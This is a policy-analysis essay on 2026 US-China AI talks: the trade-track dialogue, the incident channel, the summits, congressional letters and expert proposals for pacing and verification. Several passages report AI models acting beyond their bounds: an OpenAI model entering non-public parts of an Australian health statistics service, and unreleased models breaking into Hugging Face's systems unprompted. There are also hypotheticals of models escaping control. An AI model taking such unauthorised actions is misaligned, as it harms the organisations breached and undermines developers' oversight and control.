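The two versions of a halt differ by the size of the lead, so a smaller lead makes them easier to reconcile. Nuclear history offers some support for this. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The two countries began negotiating missile limits in 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in the number of long-range missiles, and signed an agreement in 1972. By then each side could also count the other's missiles by satellite, so near-equality was not the only change.

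Bessent's argument is therefore a better reason for talks than for limits. If he meant it literally, the United States should stop talking as China catches up, which is when both countries would be most tempted to skip safety tests. Chinese leaders who expect to catch up might also put off serious bargaining until they have. Both problems could arise soon. CSIS thought that the American technical lead in frontier models could be measured in "mere months", though Trump told Fox News that the United States led "by a lot".

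A shrinking lead would also make an agreement more valuable to the United States. With a seven-month lead, Americans can test a model for an extra three months and stay ahead whatever China does, but with a two-month lead, they can do that only if China waits too.

### September in Washington

For most of the summer the promised dialogue had no public date. On September 7 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue would take place within weeks. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied only that the two sides were in contact about AI, according to *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix Television (凤凰卫视).

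Trade negotiators finally held the AI talks. China's commerce ministry said on September 24 that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, which had just taken place in the United States. The round also covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent used the meetings to press for an incident channel.

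In the same month, Trump addressed the United Nations and called AI "super intelligence", his new name for the technology. On the morning of September 24, before he met Xi at the White House, he posted that super intelligence would be a big topic, but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the post and Bloomberg's report that Trump did not expect the summit to produce safeguards.

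Trump claimed in the post that China took the same position, but Xi did not confirm this. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted as some openness to setting boundaries. In China's account of the meeting, Xi said the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). In July, Xi had also called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

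China's stated position was therefore not to leave AI as it was, but Xi did not name a limit he would accept either. Keeping AI "under human control" could require anything from a warning label to inspectors in data centres, so a leader can endorse the idea without knowing which measures it would involve.

The White House described the results late on September 25 in a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, published a shorter text the next day, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two governments agreed on four points:

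- They had established a dialogue on AI.
- It would cover both the risks and the benefits.
- The next exchange would take place in November (the White House wrote "by November 2026").
- They would set up a communication channel for incidents.

The two governments disagreed about the forum's name. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua wrote about an "AI dialogue" and "AI-related incidents", and did not mention any agreement about terms. The Chinese government evidently did not think it had promised to change its vocabulary. The disagreement is trivial, but it is a reason to be careful when an American official reports what Xi agreed to.

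Neither government announced a limit on AI. CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries.

In the days that followed, American officials emphasised what they had not agreed to. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that this dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He had told the UN Security Council much the same a year earlier. On September 29 Trump went further, saying he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would hurt American companies (KSL,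 *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

On September 28, China's foreign ministry said it was ready to continue the talks with Washington and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), from Xinhua's Japanese service. The two governments could set up a dialogue without settling the UN's role, but they would have to address it if they wanted rules that also bound companies in other countries.

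### The incident channel and the November exchange

If a model escaped an American company's control and damaged Chinese networks, Chinese officers might think that the US government had attacked them. A quick message from Washington through the channel could prevent that mistake. Stan writes that in the trade talks before the summit, the Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times.

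A report of an accident is useful only if the other government believes it, and when two governments regularly break into each other's networks, each has reason to suspect that a reported accident was deliberate. Trump told reporters in May that when he raised cyberattacks with Xi, Xi brought up American attacks on China. "What they do, we do too," Trump said. CSIS called this a notable concession from a sitting president. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so either could mistake a technical event for an attack.

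As of mid-November, public statements had not defined an incident or explained who would staff the channel or what a government should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). One recent case shows why a definition matters. OpenAI said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that individual records were accessed.

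This would probably not count under the definition Karson and Koh proposed, since it called for no urgent, large-scale response. A government looking for early signs of models slipping out of control would still want to hear about it. But the more such cases the two governments report, the more each would reveal about the weaknesses of its leading companies.

The November exchange was supposed to deal with questions like these. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account owned by Chinese state television, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very tight in September and that the two sides had left specific problems for the next round. The account suggested three subjects. The two countries could agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, beginning with what counts as a major one. They could decide which incidents to report, how quickly,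 and what would follow if one side failed to do so. And they could let more countries take part in the discussion.

Bessent gave a different list in his November speech. He expected an exchange of methods for testing models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", along with the direct channel for alerts.

Progress was most likely on incidents, which both sides wanted to work on. But under the Chinese account, a government that failed to report incidents would face consequences, which would make a voluntary channel more like an obligation, and Kratsios had already ruled out anything resembling global governance. The Chinese list did not include pre-release testing. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought cooperation might begin with non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold it back.

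It is unclear whether the exchange took place. On October 8 a reporter asked Mao when it would happen and whether senior officials would attend, and Mao referred the question to the "competent authorities", according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. On November 17 EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen that week would advance the dialogue, so officials might count a conversation there as the exchange. But China's account of the meeting does not mention a session of the dialogue or any result from one. Even if a round took place, it would be weak evidence of progress without a published date, list of participants or outcome.

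### Shenzhen

Three days before the presidents met again, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips for China. The new measures also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. Renting had been a way around the older rules, since a company can train a model on a chip without importing it.

The restrictions followed from Bessent's argument, because an administration that considers its lead a condition for talking to China has a reason to protect that lead while it talks. On November 20 he said that American companies needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using against computer networks. A scandal at Nvidia may also have affected the timing. Jensen Huang resigned as the company's chief executive that month over a relationship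 with an alleged Chinese spy, which drew attention to Nvidia's business in China. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless.

Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence, but they had bought few. In May Trump said that Beijing had not approved purchases because "they want to develop their own", and in November Bessent still saw a "paucity of orders". The Chinese government apparently preferred to go without the chips, which counts against Howard Lutnick's hope that sales would make Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

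The United States also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries shortly before the summit. When a reporter asked Mao on November 16 whether this would affect the presidents' meeting, she objected to "closed and exclusive" groups and said the two sides were still in contact about the meeting, according to 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. China went ahead with the meeting despite the agreement and the new restrictions.

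Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, during a summit of Pacific Rim countries. EconoTimes reported that Trump told the summit the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two leaders' approaches as opposites.

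Trump sounded more open to safeguards in an NBC interview. He said that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance. A leader can want safeguards and still oppose global rules, for example by preferring that each country set its own. Because Trump did not define the minimum, it was unclear whether either country already met it.

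The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed on the military use of AI. China's account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), does not mention such an agreement.

| Subject | What Americans said | China's account |
|---|---|---|
| Military decisions | Bessent: both presidents agreed that humans must be involved | Not mentioned |
| Safeguards in general | Trump: both want at least a minimum, not yet defined | Xi: the two countries should communicate and coordinate to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |
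| Cooperation | Bessent, before the summit: testing methods and incident alerts | Trump: more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" |
| Global rules | Trump: opposed | Not mentioned |

Bessent said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but later in the interview he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation". The second wording is weaker because it would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a person had approved the operation, while the first would require a person's involvement in each choice. Either would go further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

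The claim depends on one American official, Bessent, who made it in a television interview. China has neither confirmed nor denied it, and Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with his account. In 2024, by contrast, the White House published agreed wording after more than a year of negotiation. Until China confirms the 2026 agreement or someone publishes its text, the safest conclusion is that the presidents discussed the subject and Bessent thought they agreed.

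According to China's account, the two countries did agree on one written document, an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", the name the two presidents gave their countries' relationship in May. In that account, China did not say whether the plan will cover AI.

### A change of belief or a result of better trade relations

Trump and Xi stopped a trade war at Busan in October 2025, but Trump's officials did not publicly take up Xi's suggestion of working together on AI. Better trade relations were therefore not enough to make the administration want AI talks. Anthropic announced Mythos between Busan and the Beijing summit, and officials proposed a new channel after that announcement.

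Their proposals are also what one would expect from people who had become worried about powerful models. Keeping such models from terrorists, exchanging test methods and warning each other about incidents would do nothing for farm exports or tariffs. If the administration had only wanted to make a friendly gesture towards Xi, it could have offered joint research or relaxed the chip restrictions, but it tightened those restrictions instead. This is moderately good evidence that officials had come to think AI would become dangerous sooner. They had described the same dangers in 2025, so their views had changed more about urgency than about principle.

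Trade shaped much of how the talks took place. In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. In 2026 the treasury secretary negotiated as part of a round of trade talks, and the press learned of the first session from China's commerce ministry. China also had reasons to like this arrangement. Geopolitechs thinks China saw even the 2024 talks largely as a way to stabilise relations, and in September 2026 China's foreign ministry described the AI dialogue as part of building a stable relationship. In China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi's remark on AI comes after his remarks on Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal immigrants and telephone fraud.

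Better trade relations probably also made AI talks politically easier. Trump wanted Xi to buy more from American farmers. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that progress on easy subjects could build trust for hard ones such as AI. An incident channel was an easy result to announce at a summit, because neither country had to give anything up and both could call it an achievement.

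Both explanations are partly right. Mythos gave American officials a reason to talk to China about AI, and the trade talks gave them regular meetings at which to do it. But there is no evidence that Trump had changed his mind about limits. In May he wanted some safeguards but thought competition made them difficult, in September he wanted to leave AI where it was, and in November he wanted a minimum that he did not define. These statements do not form a trend. Kratsios's position on global governance did not change either. The administration had accepted only the least demanding kinds of cooperation, none of which would slow down an American company.

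The U.S.-China trade truce runs until January 10, 2027. If it collapses but the two governments keep the AI channel open, that would be much stronger evidence of a changed belief than anything they said in 2026.

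## 2026: Congress and policy experts divide over what to negotiate

### A hearing on American dominance

On June 11, 2026, four weeks after Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing, the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing titled "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance". Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said the country could not afford to let China "gain a technological edge". Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) described support in both parties for keeping the US lead in AI.

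The hearing is good evidence that both parties wanted the United States to stay ahead, but a session on "American dominance" was unlikely to bring out anyone's views on talks with China. Banks favoured limited talks. On May 13 he had written to Bessent and four other senior officials that it was "wholly appropriate" to put AI on the Beijing agenda, according to *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). In the same letter he wanted America to be first to build AI that outperforms people at improving AI, and he doubted whether anyone yet knew how to control superintelligence.

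At the time, the government dealt with dangerous models mainly by trying to keep them from foreigners. The day after the hearing, it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the company responded by withdrawing Fable from public use, and officials later lifted the restriction on Fable but not on Mythos.

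### The July breaches and the September warnings

In July OpenAI and Anthropic caused further alarm when both disclosed that their unreleased models had hacked other organisations' sites, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). During a test, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems and databases of Hugging Face, an AI startup, without being told to. Both companies paused training on new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards.

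The next month, a group of Senate Democrats wrote to the administration that the government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge". But they also complained that unpredictable federal decisions could push customers towards Chinese models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*.

By early September, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter urging Washington to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They feared that AI systems that help build their successors would soon improve faster than people could understand or control. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which did not define pacing. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same month,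 warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Other current and former employees of both companies spoke publicly about the danger.

Within a week, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to test advanced AI. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Trump responded to the general alarm by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

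The breaches and warnings clearly made Congress more willing to discuss extreme risks, since members cited them as the reason, but they may have changed few minds. Hawley and Blumenthal already had their bill, and Solender describes several of the measures as existing proposals that drew renewed interest. The coming summit also gave members a reason to write about China that month. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) observed that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the two presidents' agenda.

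### Seventeen senators ask for an agreement

On September 23, the day before Trump received Xi at the White House, 17 Democratic senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on frontier models, in a letter led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. The other signatories included Maria Cantwell and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrats on the Commerce and Banking Committees respectively, as well as Ben Ray Luján and Tammy Duckworth.

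The senators wanted the two governments to discuss standards for developing and testing models, ways to monitor them, human control over autonomous systems, and "technological verification" of any agreement, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They called existing safeguards in both countries insufficient. American companies test their models before release under a voluntary scheme. China reportedly requires testing and registration for some uses of AI, but the senators were unsure how consistently officials applied the rules.

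The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Enikos' *17 Δημοκρατικοί γερουσιαστές πιέζουν τον Τραμπ για συμφωνία-ορόσημο με τον Σι* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's coverage, describes the request as one for a mutual slowdown or temporary pause and contrasts it with Trump's rejection of limits at the United Nations. This was the letter's most demanding request and its most cautiously worded, so a senator could sign without promising to support any particular pause.

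Even so, it was a large step for members of Congress. A year earlier, the most prominent bill on working with Chinese AI researchers was Hawley's proposal to forbid it.

Twenty-nine House Democrats had sent a milder letter to Rubio and Bessent on September 18. *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) lists four aims: shared standards and red lines, a standing channel for emergencies, measures to keep advanced AI from third parties, and dialogue between the two countries' researchers. The administration already supported versions of the emergency channel and the measures on third parties. The House members justified talks by the danger of miscalculation and by risks "that neither country can manage alone", not by any improvement in relations with Beijing.

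The senators who signed had not become friendlier to the Chinese government either. In May, Duckworth had joined Banks and 14 other senators from both parties in cosponsoring a tough resolution on China (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). Van Hollen, Warren and Luján signed a separate demand that Trump restore export controls he had suspended in trade talks (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Schumer, Warren and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*).

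Warren took both positions on September 23. The day the letter went to Trump, she also joined Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, at a news conference opposing the sale of advanced chips to China. Schumer said Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Export controls and a mutual pause are compatible if the controls preserve the American lead until an agreement exists.

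### How partisan the shift was

Everyone who signed either letter was a Democrat, but the signatories made up just over a third of the Senate's Democratic caucus and about one in seven House Democrats. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, still described AI as a race when he said in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the country could improve safety without losing to China.

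Democrats had a partisan reason to write. Midterm elections were six weeks away, and a letter to a Republican president who had called the danger a hoax carried no political risk for them. But a purely partisan letter would probably have attacked the summit. The senators instead supported Trump's talks and urged him to conduct them himself, which would have given him credit for any agreement. Van Hollen and Duckworth had also called dialogue with China important in May, in a statement by Senate Foreign Relations Democrats that otherwise criticised Trump's meeting with Xi, so for those two at least, the change was in what they wanted from talks.

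Republican leaders mostly opposed restraint. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could slow down if they wanted to, but "we cannot have a moratorium" because America would lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). That objection would not apply to a pause that China also kept. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was about to retire, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules.

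*Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold 2026) reports that Todd Young, another Indiana Republican, went further and asked Rubio on September 24 to arrange formal discussions about AI's dangers between the National Security Council and outside experts. Young feared attacks on hospitals and electric grids. He wanted the council to meet with AI developers and cyber specialists, not Chinese officials.

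The parties worked together more easily on rules for American companies. Besides the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, members from both parties sponsored one that would make developers publish their plans for catastrophic risks and another that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models. In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee also voted 42 to 0 for a bill requiring advanced chips to carry a location-tracking mechanism. Concern about dangerous AI grew in both parties in 2026, but only Democrats publicly asked for a broad agreement with China.

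Outside Congress, the division was less clear. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to secure a "strong international agreement" with Xi. Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both spoke at a conference on AI legislation in September.

Other members wanted the United States to impose limits at home. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar had signed the House letter five days earlier, so he evidently saw a domestic ban and talks with China as complementary.

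In December Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on developing advanced AI models and building data centres, and for a halt to chip sales to China. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, quotes her saying that Republicans "had their shot and they did absolutely nothing". An immediate pause would not wait for Beijing to agree, so her proposal comes close to a unilateral slowdown, with the chip ban limiting how far China could catch up. Slotkin had also opposed chip sales in 2025, and her call for a pause shows that a senator could come to support slowing American AI without trusting China any more than before.

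### How much to ask of Beijing

Policy experts who favoured talks disagreed about what the two governments should try to achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July, wanted a modest exchange of technical practice. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had similar aims. Sheehan (2026) called his approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. In September the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wanted officials to start discussing how to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, had proposed agreements binding both countries.

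| Proposal | What the governments would do | Limits on development | Chip export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Regularly exchange methods for finding and reducing risks | Possibly later, after trust has grown | Not part of the talks |
| Sheehan | Share threats and safety practices while each acts on its own | A bonus, not the immediate goal | Not a bargaining chip |
| Singer | Discuss how to test models for extreme risks | No "grand bargain" | No easing in return for safety promises |
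| Center for American Progress | Define the threats that would require slower development, and set up a working group | The purpose of the talks | A distraction from the main subject |
| McGuire | Negotiate agreements on AI safety | Some for China, modest ones for the United States | Tighter, and not part of the talks |

MacCarthy and Schonander oppose bargaining with China. They propose that technical experts meet regularly to discuss cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and errors such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. They would not press China to give up open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to weaken its companies.

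Scientists in neither country know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. Until they do, Sheehan argues, it matters more that both countries learn to build it safely than that they follow the same rules. He would share, even with an adversary, a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's system for registering and testing models, though not from its censorship.

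The Center for American Progress argued that such exchanges would be too slow, because safety researchers need time most of all. It wanted the September talks to produce an emergency line, a definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a joint commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a statement by the two presidents about losing control of it. The center took the quoted phrase from a Chinese state television post, which had said that talks should distinguish such threats from ordinary technological competition. The governments soon agreed on an incident channel and another round of talks, but announced no definition and nothing about pacing.

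The choice between these plans depends mainly on how soon dangerous systems arrive. If AI systems will soon improve themselves with little human help, years of confidence-building would finish too late. If that is further off, demanding limits early might confirm Chinese suspicions and spoil the modest exchange. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach "might well prove insufficient" and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

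Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in ChinaTalk, surveyed seven former officials who had taken part in government talks with China and six participants in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. They rated 12 topics from 1 to 5, both for the chance of meaningful progress and for their importance in reducing serious risks.

Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave it a better than even chance on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Participants in unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined the two ratings, the leading topics also included chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, safeguards on models' biological abilities, and terrorists or other non-state actors.

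Thirteen people, most from Kimmel's own professional network, cannot represent American experts. The difference between the groups is still plausible, because former officials have seen Chinese negotiators walk away, while people in unofficial dialogues talk mainly to Chinese scientists who already care about safety. Kimmel concludes that the most promising topics are those where the two governments' interests already align. A training pause was not among the leading topics, and Kimmel calls one plan for a pause "wide-eyed".

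### Whether China wants limits or chips

Critics worry that Beijing would use safety talks to try to obtain chips. At Geneva in 2024 the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss export controls, and the following year the Trump administration eased some controls in trade negotiations. If Washington badly wants a safety agreement, China could demand more in return.

Almost all supporters of talks reply that the United States should refuse to make concessions on chips in return. Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials wanted only chips, because he thinks a government that takes precautions only as a concession will carry them out badly. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave export controls to a separate forum. Keeping the two issues apart was already hard in September, when the AI talks took place during a round of trade negotiations.

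Congress could go further by setting export policy in law, as Warren wanted, so that the president could not bargain it away. Republicans had agreed to put the chip-tracking bill and another on chip-making equipment into the annual defence bill, which was stuck until after the elections. Industry groups were lobbying against both. If both bills became law, American negotiators could truthfully tell Beijing that they had less to offer, and people who feared a bad bargain would have less reason to oppose talks.

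But then China would need another reason to agree. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a national security think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in foundation models and in the hardware to run them, and would gain by slowing everyone else down "while China tries to speed up". NIPP's objection to limits therefore depends on China secretly breaking the deal, because China would stay behind if both countries really stopped where they were.

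Kimmel expects China to do nearly the opposite. He compares its position in AI to its position in nuclear weapons, where it appears to be building up to equality with the United States instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. On this view, Chinese leaders would see a pause as a disguised attempt to hold them back. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development along with continued chip restrictions, the state-run Global Times in September called his plan a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). That reaction fits Kimmel's account better than NIPP's, but because Amodei proposed both things together, it does not show what Beijing would think of a pause without new restrictions.

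"We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on September 8. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive and author, called this common belief "complete BS" in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. No American government has publicly offered China a mutual pause, so neither man can cite a test of his view.

The Center for American Progress argues that Beijing has a selfish motive to accept an agreement. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. Party leaders probably believe they can control Chinese companies, so they would worry more about an American company releasing a model too soon under pressure from investors. This argument is reasonable, but it implies that China has a stronger motive to want limits on American companies than to accept them for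 its own. The state television post similarly said that Washington should first prove that any rules bind firms such as Anthropic.

### Promises that nobody can check

Banks, a Republican, supported narrow talks but argued against broad ones. In his May letter he wrote that people calling for an arms control agreement ignored the Chinese Communist Party's "long history of deception" and the fact that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. He added that adversaries had often violated even nuclear agreements.

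The 17 senators used the same history to support their case, since Washington and Moscow had agreed on limits and ways of checking them despite their hostility. Both sides can find examples. In 1983 American satellites used to verify the 1972 treaty on missile defences discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke it. The discovery came in time for Washington to respond, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. But the convention banning biological weapons, also signed in 1972, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous germ weapons programme that the West understood only after scientists defected.

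AI could resemble either case. A training run can look like any other use of a data centre, much as a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory. But the largest models require huge numbers of chips, which inspectors can count. NIPP calls it a "category error" to apply arms control's method of counting and capping weapons to AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs, such as computing power, chip factories and talent. Yet proposals to verify a slowdown mostly involve counting one of those inputs, computing power. The chip-tracking bill, whose lead sponsor is the Republican Tom Cotton, would help develop a tool for doing so. NIPP's objection is stronger against promises about what a model can do or how an army uses it, since inspectors could not check either by counting chips.

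Banks also proposed a way to avoid the problem. If a safety measure would be in America's interest even if China cheated, he wrote, it is worth asking the Chinese to do the same. Suppose a precaution is worth *a* to the United States alone and a further *b* if China joins in. If the probability that China keeps its word is *p*, the expected value is *a* + *pb*. Banks requires *a* to be positive, so the expected value is positive however small *p* is, and a broken promise would leave the United States no worse off than if it had acted alone.

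A pause fails this test for the poll respondent described at the start, because slowing alone would leave her worse off than racing. Banks would reject a pause more firmly, because he thinks America must be first to build AI that can improve itself. But someone who agrees with Slotkin that America should pause anyway could apply the same test and conclude that Washington should invite China to join.

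Other measures do not require the United States to trust China. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States could publish some research on controlling AI even if China published none, because Americans would also benefit from safer Chinese models. In Sheehan's exchanges, Americans could ask Chinese officials who claim to take a danger seriously how they test for it. He argues that Americans can learn a good deal this way, since people who have not thought about the problem will struggle to answer. American officials could learn whether China understood a risk, but not whether it was observing a limit.

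### The record of failed dialogues

Kimmel lists several reasons to expect little from official talks. China suspended military and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. When the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, the Chinese military did not put the call through. Governments may also enter talks without intending to act, to look responsible or to delay binding rules. The terms used may be misleading too, since Chinese officials who call for "secure and controllable" AI may mean technology that foreigners cannot control.

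Singer thinks an important cause of the 2024 failure has weakened, because Chinese institutions have since begun to study extreme risks. Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for such risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. Singer also expects Chinese models to match Mythos's hacking abilities soon, which would give Beijing the same problem as Washington. This is good evidence that the two countries' scientists could now hold a useful conversation, but weaker evidence that their governments could, because a laboratory's tests do not bind the officials who decide what China will agree to.

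Either government could still send the wrong people to the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the party's most senior leaders, which would give the talks authority but could make them political again. Asia Society counts nine American agencies and departments with some relevant expertise, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating models or negotiating with China about risk.

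Such obstacles are a reason to expect little from talks, but not a reason to avoid them unless failed talks would do harm. Talks could do harm if governments used them as an excuse to postpone rules at home. To prevent this, the 17 senators insisted that Congress and the companies should not wait for Beijing. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement "may be near impossible" but that the presidents did not need one. She argued that if they acknowledged that AI endangers both countries, officials and scientists would have the political cover to continue the work.

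## Company leaders and commentators who changed their position, and those who did not

Dario Amodei, the Anthropic chief executive whose plan Global Times called a "Cold War playbook", has written at length about China and AI since 2024, so his positions can be compared over time. He is the best-documented example of a company leader who came to favour slower development. He does not appear to trust the Chinese government any more than he did in 2024.

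### Amodei before 2026

In "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to build powerful AI quickly, keep chips from their adversaries and gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. He hoped that even its worst adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing and took the same offer.

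DeepSeek's success in January 2025 prompted Amodei to write a second essay, in which he argued that export controls mattered more than ever. He thought America and friendly countries might gain a "commanding and long-lasting lead" if China could not get millions of chips (quoted in Murrell, 2025, *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle*). Even a temporary lead might become permanent, he thought, because AI systems would help to build better AI systems. He told ChinaTalk that people new to the subject had drawn the wrong conclusions from a cheap Chinese model, when costs had been falling across the industry for years.

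His company took the same position in Washington. In Senate testimony for Anthropic that December, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most important factor within American control that could let China catch up. He added that Anthropic had stopped serving companies anywhere whose majority owners were in China or other restricted countries.

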